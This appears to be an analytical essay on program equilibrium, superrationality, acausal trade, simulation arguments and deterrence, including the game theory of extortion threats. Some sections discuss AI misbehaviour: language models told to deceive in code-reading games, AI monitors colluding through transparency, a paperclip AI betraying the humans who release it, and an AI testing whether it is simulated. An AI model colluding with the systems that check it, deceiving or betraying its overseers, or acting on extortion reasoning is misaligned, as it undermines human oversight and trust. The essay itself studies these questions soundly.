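There is no endless regress because neither program runs the other. Both look for a finite proof, which doesn't have to follow one program examining the other examining the first. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. PA can then also prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. Since □P → P, P is true. So if S is provable, then P is true, which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, and from S and the fact that S is provable it proves P.

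Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs differ. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. PA can prove this implication, so Löb's theorem yields "A and B". Differences in spacing or programming language therefore no longer prevent cooperation. The two programs can even use different axioms, provided that these share a strong enough common core.

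The outcome depends on which move the programs try to prove. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. The argument above still works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so they defect against each other and get 1 each, even though they sound more trusting than FairBot. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where one has to take care to set up the good one.

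### A shorter proof for groups

The logician's detour through the sentence S turns out to be unnecessary if the agents use a slightly different test. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains a result by James Payor for a group of any size. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let ⊢ mean "it is provable that". Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

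Critch reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it does cooperate. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Then a proof of trustworthiness would lead everyone to cooperate. This satisfies the lemma's condition, so everyone cooperates.

The proof has six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
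2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). Line 1 is provable, so anyone with a proof of x can turn it into a proof of □x → x.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the lemma's condition.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This follows by chaining lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). We have just proved line 4, and PA can verify that a proof of it exists.
6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Critch's earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, says the equivalent argument takes about 18 lines if it has to include a proof of Löb's theorem. The shorter proof may matter less than how the two approaches handle uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post on the same forums, points out that Löb's theorem has no natural counterpart for probabilities. An agent can be nearly sure that its opinion about a claim is accurate while thinking the claim very unlikely. The post also finds cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, since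 it can depend on exactly which axioms each side uses, even when both sides trust both sets. It suggests that Payor's lemma would be easier to extend to probabilities. Agents that can't read each other's code would need some such probabilistic version, although Critch has argued that even distant agents could rely on proofs.

### Testing how the opponent treats others

FairBot gets 10 against a program that always cooperates, but could get 15 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

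Each entry below is the payoff to the program named at the left of the row.

| | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | 15 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The two tests need different axioms. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. So PrudentBot must assume that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, for the test involving the defector. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it could not cooperate with its own copy.

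PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column of the table, but it isn't the best program against every opponent. For example, one possible opponent cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with unconditional cooperators. FairBot gets 10 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful definition of optimality that some program of the same type as FairBot and PrudentBot could meet, but they ran into obstacles with each natural definition.

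### Proofs on a real computer

No computer can carry out FairBot's instructions as stated, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a proof exists. A practical version has to stop at some point, say after checking every proof of up to k characters. This brings back the worry about circularity, because the program cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof within that limit that the copy cooperates, and the copy cooperates only if it finds such a proof about the program. One might expect a proof that covers the whole search to be longer than k characters.

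Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) shows that this fear is unfounded if k is large enough. It proves a version of Löb's theorem for proof systems with limited resources and uses it to show that bounded programs can cooperate without being exploitable. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough to include the proof.

The agents may need far more computing power than anyone has, even though they don't need an infinite amount. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and a practical program has to find one in a reasonable time. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. On AXRP, Filan and Oesterheld both treat the results as a model of agents with good grounds for their beliefs about each other. Filan says he doesn't know whether something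 like Löb's theorem holds when those grounds are weaker than proof.

### Copying a simulated opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents the endless loop that can occur when two programs simulate each other. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

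Suppose two players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each program has a 95% chance of starting a simulation, in which the simulated program has a 95% chance of starting another, and so on. The chain averages 19 simulations and ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and each program before it copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

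A constant defector gets 15 against this program when it cooperates outright, and 1 when it simulates. On average the defector gets

15ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 14ε.

A player who submits a cooperative program gets 10, which is more than constant defection gets if ε is below 9/14, or about 0.64. Occasional defection can still do better. At ε = 0.6, an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.9, choosing independently on each run, gets about 10.08. With these payoffs, ε has to be at most ½ to remove the gain from occasional defection too. A smaller ε also means that the program loses less to defectors, but it makes the chains of simulations longer.

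The simulating program takes only a few lines of code, and it can face a neural network that nobody can interpret, because it only has to run the network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it can also cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate, either outright or by copying FairBot. If FairBot can prove that the simulating program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates. This reasoning is circular in the same way as when two FairBots meet, and Löb's theorem again implies that both programs cooperate. This is encouraging for agents that can't coordinate in advance, since their programmers might choose quite different methods.

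Simulation is harder with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program has two opponents to simulate, so it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below ½, that is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Simulating one opponent at random would avoid this, but the program may then be unable to tell whom to punish. If it sees player 2 defect, player 2 may be defecting unprovoked or may be punishing player 3.

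*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player in each earlier round, using the sequence with numbers removed from the start. This lowers the simulated programs' counts, which limits how deep the simulations can go and ensures that they stop. The simulated programs can't detect that they are in a simulation, and each program receives a full history of who defected when.

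### Unequal bargains and extortion

So far every cooperative equilibrium has given the two players the same payoff. Tennenholtz also proved a much broader result, a "folk theorem" like those economists have for repeated games. Any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, are the result of some program equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player whose opponent always defects can get 1 by defecting too.

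The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which contains the agreed strategies. If all the texts match, each program plays its player's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the others' programs play strategies that hold that player to its minimax payoff.

The theorem doesn't require the agreed strategies to be fair. Suppose Ann cooperates half the time and Ben always does. Ann gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 15 = 12.5, and Ben gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If Ben submits any other program, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch. If Ann cooperates only one time in ten, she gets 14.5 and Ben gets 1. This is still an equilibrium, because Ben still can't get more than 1 by switching.

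If the default is mutual defection, Ann's bargain is still a trade by the definitions given earlier, because Ben gets 5 instead of 1. But the theorem also covers extortion. In Baumann's example, Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Her program can press the button unless Bob's program pays. Bob's minimax payoff is zero because Alice can always press, so the outcome in which he pays and keeps $9,000 is a program equilibrium. An outcome in which he pays nearly everything he has is also an equilibrium, as is the one in which Alice never presses and Bob never pays.

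Transparency helps Alice here by making her threat credible. Bob might doubt that a person would spend $500 on pointless destruction, but he can read in her program that it will press the button if he doesn't pay. In equilibrium Bob pays, so the program never presses the button and the threat costs Alice nothing.

The theorem doesn't identify which equilibrium the players should expect, and they can fail to reach any of them. If Ben submits FairBot, it finds no proof that Ann's program cooperates, because Ann's program does so at most half the time. Both programs defect, and Ann and Ben get 1 each. FairBot protects Ben from an unequal bargain, but he forgoes the 5 he could have had. Other proposals, called safe Pareto improvements, are meant to make such clashes less harmful without settling who gets the better deal.

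Programs that simulate each other can support many of the same bargains as programs that compare their texts. With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. Simulating behaviour instead of matching texts makes cooperation more robust, but it doesn't eliminate the unfair equilibria.

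### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write them. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a constant cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Some weaker models scored below 50% until prompted to reason step by step.

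Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each copy could see its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative copies lost only a moderate amount to the others.

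The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a harder game, where players collect coins on a grid and can make each other lose points, the plain payoff maximizers always took over.

This is good evidence that models can understand a strategy from its code, and they have improved a great deal since. It is weaker evidence that transparency made them cooperate. In a match of ten rounds, programs can play tit for tat without reading any code, and the programs read their opponents' code much less after the first match. A one-shot game would be a better test of program equilibrium.

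Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, vary how much each program knows about its opponent. In their model, a program receives only a set of probabilities for which program its opponent submitted. A company might let outsiders query its AI system without showing them how it works, or two agents might know only that they come from the same family of models. If a program learns nothing about its opponent, the model reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could support and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread. They regard this as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use the same transparency to collude.

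## Can agents that cannot inspect each other trade?

If two programs can read or run each other, each has good evidence of what the other will do. Strangers who choose in isolation may know only that they face the same problem. Douglas Hofstadter argued that this is enough for them to cooperate if they are rational in the right way, and he tried the argument out on twenty friends.

### Hofstadter's experiment

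In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reported the results of a prisoner's dilemma among twenty of his friends. He asked each friend for a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which would be that person's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each per game, and two defectors earned $1 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator earned nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected. Hofstadter told his friends not to consult each other, and to maximize their own winnings without trying to beat anyone.

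Hofstadter hoped the players would notice that a valid argument is valid for everybody. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 in different states both get 39. If reason alone settles the dilemma, it settles it the same way for all twenty players. A player who sees this, and expects the others to see it too, only has to choose between $57 each if everyone cooperates and $19 each if everyone defects. To those who thought this sounded like magic, Hofstadter answered that a child who corrects 49 to 39 doesn't change what the other children wrote, only their own belief about what the others probably wrote.

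Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators he heard from had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Another friend didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third had flipped a coin. Robert Axelrod, who had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

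Hofstadter's argument is about people who accept it, so the result doesn't refute it, but the result matters a great deal to anyone playing against real people. Suppose m of the other nineteen players will reach the same answer as you by the same reasoning, c others will cooperate for other reasons, and the rest will defect. If you cooperate, you earn 3m + 3c. If you defect, the m players defect too, and you earn 19 + 4c. Cooperating is better only if 3m is greater than 19 + c, so you need at least seven like-minded players, or nine if six others cooperate anyway. Hofstadter's friends apparently included very few like-minded players, so a superrational player who knew the group well should have defected.

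Superrational players share a policy, but they don't always make the same move. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars if nobody else sends one, so nobody wins if they all send or all stay silent. The best shared policy is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it shows one particular number, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Anyone who rolls another number must stay silent, even though silence guarantees that they win nothing. Similarly, the hitchhiker must pay the driver once they reach the city, even though paying no longer benefits the hitchhiker.

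### Partners with different goals

Hofstadter's players all wanted money. The agent that values time and the agent that values space want different things, but they face matching problems. Suppose each can give the other 10 units of what the other values by giving up 1 unit of what it values itself. Each gains 9 units if they exchange favours and nothing if they don't. Each has to decide whether to give up a little to do a larger favour for an agent with different goals. If they reason about this in the same way, they will make the same choice, even though one favour produces extra time and the other extra space.

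A good trading partner reasons as the agent does but has different goals. An exact copy is the easiest partner to predict but has little to trade, because a copy whose goals cover the whole universe is already doing what the agent wants. Copies of one AI model that serve owners with different goals would be better partners. The partner also has to care about what happens where the agent is, since someone who only wants to eat ice cream gains nothing from a favour in another galaxy.

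*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) illustrates the link between such partners with an imaginary brand, X, that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. Two bearers can cooperate however different they are, but they needn't cooperate with bearers of Y, an otherwise identical brand. No such brands exist, though agents who can commit themselves in advance may achieve the same thing. Agents who can't meet to agree on a commitment must rely on a shared way of reasoning instead, and nobody knows how many distant minds reason as we do.

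### When a favour pays

An agent that isn't sure its partner exists can still work out whether a favour is worthwhile. The favour pays if

P(partner exists) × rise in its chance of helping × benefit of its help > cost of the favour.

The "rise" is the partner's chance of helping if the agent's policy is to do the favour, minus its chance if the policy is to refuse. Suppose the partner's help is worth 10 to the agent, the agent gives up 1 to do the favour, and the partner has a 0.2 chance of existing. If a policy of doing the favour raises the partner's chance of helping from 0.3 to 0.7, the rise is 0.4 and the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8, less than the agent gives up. If the chance goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the rise is 0.6 and the expected benefit is 1.2. The expected benefit equals what the agent gives up when the rise is 0.5.

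If a partner is certain to help whatever the agent does, as in the story of the apple, the agent has no reason to return the favour, because doing so doesn't make the partner more likely to help. Under CDT, the same is true of any partner the agent can't affect.

The benefit is also uncertain. If the agent has to guess what its partner wants, the partner presumably has to guess too. If each would choose a useful favour only half the time, the expected benefit falls from 10 to 5. With the other numbers unchanged, the rise would then have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

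### How doubt feeds on itself

Doubt can do more damage when each side knows that the other has doubts too. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who chose to defect, invented a game that shows this. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right until you suspect that somebody might waver and realize that the others suspect it too. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and noted that clever players may fall into it faster than slow ones. If each of the other nineteen has an independent chance of more than about 11% of pressing, pressing has the higher expected payoff.

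Stuart Armstrong found a milder version of this effect in acausal trade. His series of posts, which begins with *Acausal Trade*, places each agent in a separate room where it may or may not exist. An agent can act only in its own room, but it can give up some utility to raise another agent's. Armstrong leaves out infinite universes and avoids the question of bargaining by assuming that a fair deal benefits both sides equally.

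In his two-agent example, an agent gives up more utility for each additional favour it does. Raising the other agent's utility by x lowers its own by x²/2 in total. If both are certain to exist, the best deal is for each to raise the other's utility by 1. Each loses ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½.

Now suppose that each agent knows it exists itself but gives the other only a probability q of existing. If both follow a policy of giving x, each expects to gain qx − x²/2, which is highest when x = q. Each then gains

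q × q − q²/2 = q²/2.

At q = 0.5, each agent gains 0.125, a quarter of the gain under certainty. Trade shrinks once because the partner may not exist, and again because a partner that does exist has the same doubt and so gives less. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". It applies to anything that makes both sides expect less from each other, such as the fear that the other won't keep the bargain.

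Some trade always survives in this model, because the first small part of a favour uses almost no resources. If the agent also had to spend a fixed amount of resources, for example to work out what its partner wants, enough doubt would end the trade. Having many possible partners can make up for some of the loss. If there are n possible partners, each with probability q of existing, and helping one does not make it harder to help another, the agent gains nq²/2. A hundred partners who each have a 10% chance of existing are therefore worth as much as one who certainly exists. Armstrong concluded that the obstacles to acausal trade are mostly practical, and that a lot of trade might happen anyway if the number of potential agents were absurdly high.

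### Cooperation across a large universe

Caspar Oesterheld proposed multiverse-wide superrationality, which later writers call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that the proposal assumes the universe is probably large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilizations that can never affect each other. These civilizations may have different goals, so they could gain from trade. If some of them think about this situation as we do, our choice is evidence about theirs.

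In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with broader values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already full of it, where many people and animals suffer. If the two agents reason alike, each should do what the other would want.

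In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld explains that an agent may help someone who can never help it in return, because doing so makes it more likely that other agents in a similar position will help it. The agents don't have to check whether the others did their part, just as an agent doesn't have to check on an exact copy of itself.

Oesterheld's advice for acting on this today is fairly modest. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our wiser descendants take up the idea. He also thinks that all participants should maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Campaigning for one's own values becomes less attractive, because it is evidence that people elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

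The obvious objection is that our choices tell us very little about those of aliens. Defenders answer that a small influence on each of very many agents adds up. Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game suggests that this influence can be very small. Each player can either give every other player $2 or keep $5. Cooperating pays if it leads you to expect more than 2.5 extra cooperators. With 19 other players, each one's chance of cooperating must rise by about 13 percentage points. With a million others, a rise of 0.00025 percentage points is enough.

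But the game leaves out a loss, because each player cares only about her own bank account. In a large universe, many agents share our values, and if they decide as we do, they also give up resources to help others. Suppose that a million agents want to reduce suffering and a million want art, and that each can give up 1 unit to provide 100 to the other side. If all the suffering reducers decide to help, their cause loses a million units. If this raises each art lover's chance of helping by 0.001, a thousand more of them help, which provides only 100,000 units in return. The rise has to be greater than 0.01, however large the two groups are, as long as they are the same size. A large universe makes it nearly certain that some distant agents decide as we do, but cooperation is worthwhile only if our correlation with agents who have other goals is strong enough compared with our correlation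 with agents who share ours.

Another objection is that we don't know what distant agents want. For every civilization that would welcome a favour, there may be another that would hate it, much as Pascal's wager faces the problem of rival gods. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about their values from how evolution and culture shape values, and he favours actions that agents with many different values could welcome. That helps, but the more widely welcome an action is, the more likely it is that we already had good reasons to do it.

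It may also be unclear what counts as cooperating. Hofstadter's friends had two options, and one was plainly cooperative. Civilizations have very different options, and may disagree about what each would have done by default or how much weight each deserves. Defenders suggest that they could all make the same abstract commitment, to benefit the combined values of everyone who takes part. But "everyone who takes part" may not describe the same group from each civilization's position, and the commitment still doesn't determine how much weight each civilization's values get.

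Knowing what the other party did can also remove the correlation. If a distant superintelligence already knows what humanity did, its choice gives it no new evidence about humanity's. An agent using EDT then has no reason to return the favour, just as it has no reason to pay the driver after the rescue. So ECL may require partners to be updateless as well as similar.

Some people use the evidentialist's wager to argue that even committed causal theorists should act on ECL. They claim that the stakes are so much higher if correlated choices matter that even a small probability of this should decide what to do. With a 1% probability and stakes a thousand times higher, the evidential considerations count about ten times as much as the causal ones. However, the same reasoning would favor any theory that posits large enough stakes. ECL's defenders are uneasy about betting on philosophical views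 they find absurd, and they prefer to argue that alternatives to CDT are plausible in their own right.

Oesterheld has estimated in conversation that acting on ECL would benefit his values about as much as multiplying his resources, and those of the like-minded agents he correlates with, by 1.5 to 5. This is a guess, and few people work on the question. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where some of the research took place, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

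### Partners who may be simulating you

An agent has a different reason to help a distant party if that party may be simulating it. Suppose a simulator runs N copies of an agent, each with the same memories and apparent surroundings as the original, so none of them can tell which one it is. If the agent considers all N + 1 possibilities equally likely, its probability of being a copy is N/(N + 1), which is 50% with one copy and 99% with 99 copies.

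The simulator rewards each copy that does what it wants. If the reward is worth r and complying costs c, complying pays when

N/(N + 1) × r > c.

If the reward is worth 10 and complying loses the agent 1, a single copy is enough, because the expected reward is ½ × 10 = 5. This requires no unusual decision theory. An agent using CDT accepts the reasoning because, if it is a copy, complying causes the reward. The original also complies but gets nothing for it. That may be what the simulator wanted, since it has influenced someone it might have no other way to reach.

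The formula assumes that the agent knows the simulator exists. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that a simulator exists and runs a million copies of the agent. On one view, the agent is almost certainly in a world without copies, so the probability that it is a copy is about 0.1%. On another, it should weight the number of possible copies by their probability, which gives an average of a thousand copies for each original and a probability of about 99.9%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and the agent's decision here depends on the answer.

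The copies must also be unable to tell that they are copies. Soares doubts that humans could fool a superintelligent AI in this way, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation inside it. The AI could test for this by trying to factor a very large number, or by checking whether the stock market responds realistically to its trades. Soares expects that an AI in the real world would recognize that its world is real.

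Even an agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation must still work out which simulator to please. One might reward an AI for being kind to humans, another for achieving its own goals efficiently, and another for making corkscrews. Without evidence about which simulators exist, the agent has no particular reason to be kind.

Finally, the reward has to be something the agent wants. Soares considers an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible. Humans hope it will give them half of the reachable universe, and they promise to run many simulations of it and to spend 1% of the universe on paperclips if it does. The AI can turn the whole universe into paperclips if it refuses, but it gets at most 51% (its own half plus the 1%) if it accepts. Running more simulations makes the AI more confident that it is in one, but doesn't create more real paperclips. The N/(N + 1) argument works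 best on agents that care about what happens to them personally, whichever copy they are.

### A society of civilizations

Andrew Critch thinks that stories about simulation have misled people about acausal trade. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that civilizations waste computing power by simulating each other simulating each other, when they could instead write arguments or proofs about each other using results such as Payor's lemma. He also thinks that looking for partners one by one is inefficient, because a civilization could produce something that many others value and be rewarded by all of them.

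Critch suggests that civilizations would agree on norms as well as trades. Each would have some influence on what the whole society tolerates, because it could, for example, refuse to deal with those who behave badly. He expects many of the norms to concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. A typical norm would be to get someone's consent before entering their home or, on a larger scale, before filling their part of the universe with copies of yourself. Such a norm is simple enough for minds everywhere to think of, and each can expect the others to think of it too. Critch believes that moral philosophers have been reasoning in a similar way for centuries.

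This makes it easier to identify the favour, because an agent can follow a common norm without modelling anyone in particular. But the norms may not be the ones Critch expects. Wei Dai asked why civilizations wouldn't simply work out their values and merge them into a single utility function. Critch answered that merging is risky, since a civilization could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share, and that deciding whether and how to merge is a question about boundaries. Dai also suspects that many civilizations lose control of their AI systems, in which case most of the traders might be AIs that nobody intended to create. Another commenter on Critch's post thinks that aggressively expanding civilizations would end up with the most resources, and so the most influence.

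Human morality may also be a poor guide to what such a society would want. One critic imagines that most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals, for some reason we can't know. There would then be a norm against them, and we would be breaking it without knowing it.

### What do humans have to offer?

Soares argues that agents with the right decision theory cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. He is responding to people who expect a powerful AI with such a theory to leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because agents of that kind cooperate. For example, an agent using FDT takes both boxes if the predictor filled the opaque one without considering what the agent would do, and it defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it.

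Suppose that humans have an AI that wants only paperclips, and can choose whether to release it. They study its code, estimate a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe is better than they would get from the next AI. Soares points out that they can't tell an AI that would keep the bargain from one that would betray them, so they would release either, and the one that betrays them ends up with twice as many paperclips. An AI gains from keeping the bargain only if the humans can tell which kind they have and release only the kind that keeps it. They would also have to specify what they want it to do with their half. Soares thinks that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to do all this could probably build one that shared their values, and would have no need to bargain.

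Soares's main argument is that a human who understands decision theory but can't distinguish an honest AI from a treacherous one has given neither of them a reason to give anything in return. A single star system is such a tiny share of the reachable universe that giving it might still be worthwhile if there were even a very small chance that the humans could tell the two apart. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could rule out that chance, which he thinks would take about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide. His main argument doesn't depend on this guess, which is about a mind nobody has seen.

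*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reaches a similar conclusion about bargains with distant minds. Its author would want at least a planet-sized brain before simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. The paper compares humanity in any acausal society to a child in a room full of adults.

Critch strongly suspects that acausal norms aren't compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and he doesn't claim that the norms would protect us from our own AI systems. He therefore disagrees with Soares less than it first appears. Soares asks whether an AI would keep its side of a trade with humans who can't tell whether it will, while Critch asks which rules a great many civilizations might all find reasons to follow. An AI might follow such rules with its equals and still give nothing to the humans who built it. Soares allows that aliens might buy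 our stored minds from the AI and give us somewhere to live, but he bases this hope on their compassion rather than on the AI's decision theory.

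## When does a policy of retaliation pay, and when does it defeat itself?

An agent can also try to influence distant parties by threatening them, but if a target refuses anyway, retaliating comes too late to change the refusal. Philosophers and military strategists studied this problem, mainly because of nuclear weapons, long before anyone discussed acausal threats.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't rely on a bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered it, but would also kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race. The nation therefore has strong reason to intend to retaliate, even though it would have conclusive reason not to do so if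 attacked. Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying" because, if they succeed in deterring an attack, they are never acted on.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that someone who wants to deter others can benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. *Double Deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) quotes his remark that it doesn't always help to be "fully rational, cool headed, and in control of one's country". A small country may keep a large one out if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

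Kavka adds that a rational and moral agent may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, because it knows it will have conclusive reasons not to do so. Making a pledge won't help. The agent could instead hand control to someone vengeful or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither is available, it may have to turn itself into the sort of agent that would retaliate, which Kavka describes as corrupting oneself for a good cause.

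### One decision or two?

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that the agent needs no such device, because retaliating is rational. MacIntosh reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991). Intending to retaliate is the best way to prevent the attack, so the intention is rational. A rational agent can't intend to do what it considers irrational. So retaliating must be rational too, provided nothing has changed except that the threat has failed, a possibility the agent allowed for when it made the threat. An agent using UDT reasons similarly when it pays the driver after the rescue.

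David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention to retaliate today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, which we can judge separately. In a case like Kavka's, forming the intention is right and retaliating is wrong. He admits that the right act may, sadly, cause the wrong one. Causal theorists say much the same about Newcomb's problem when they approve of being a one-boxer but not of taking one box.

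Another critic, Mark Vorobej, grants Gauthier that we should judge acts by the dispositions behind them, but observes that the best disposition changes. Before the attack it is best to be disposed to retaliate, and afterwards it is best not to be. MacIntosh finds this compelling and suggests that the agent should instead change its preferences so that it wants revenge, and then retaliating gets it something it wants. Lewis had considered a similar idea and answered that retaliating would satisfy the new desire but still not serve the agent's desires as a whole.

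In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier partly gave up his view after comparing threats with promises. Suppose two farmers agree to help with each other's harvest. The one whose crops ripen first has to keep his promise only after he has had the help he wanted, so even after keeping it he is better off than if he had never promised. Now suppose they share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops contributing. He has to carry out the threat only if it fails, and then he is worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier concluded that an agent should act on a commitment only if doing so still leaves the agent better off than making no commitment would have. On this test, the hitchhiker pays the driver, but an agent has no reason to carry out a single failed threat.

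A policy of making many threats can still pass the test. A firm that punishes competitors for cutting prices may lose money by punishing one of them and still have gained from the policy overall. Gauthier makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would do the threatener more harm if carried out than the whole policy could ever make up for. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, asks why past gains should matter, since the firm keeps its earlier profits whether or not it retaliates today.

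These disagreements affect who can make an acausal threat. A target who knows that the threatener uses CDT can probably ignore the threat, since a CDT agent sees no reason to use resources to harm a target that has already refused. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think that Gauthier's original calculation makes sense only if some prior commitment guarantees that the threatener will follow through. The plausible threateners are therefore agents that choose policies and stick to them, and agents built to punish. Even an agent of the first kind would threaten only if it expected to gain from the policy.

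### How many targets must comply?

Alice's button, from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, shows when the policy is profitable. Suppose that she demands $1,000 each from many people and spends $500 to destroy the $10,000 of anyone who refuses. Suppose also that a fraction c of them comply, and that nobody would have paid her otherwise. Her average gain per target is

1,000c − 500(1 − c) = 1,500c − 500.

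This is above zero when c is greater than 1/3. In general, if D is the demand and K is what it costs to carry out the threat, the policy pays when

c > K / (D + K).

A threatener who asks for more can therefore face more refusals without losing money, as long as the higher demand doesn't make people less likely to comply. The $10,000 of harm matters only because it affects how many people comply, and it doesn't appear in the formula.

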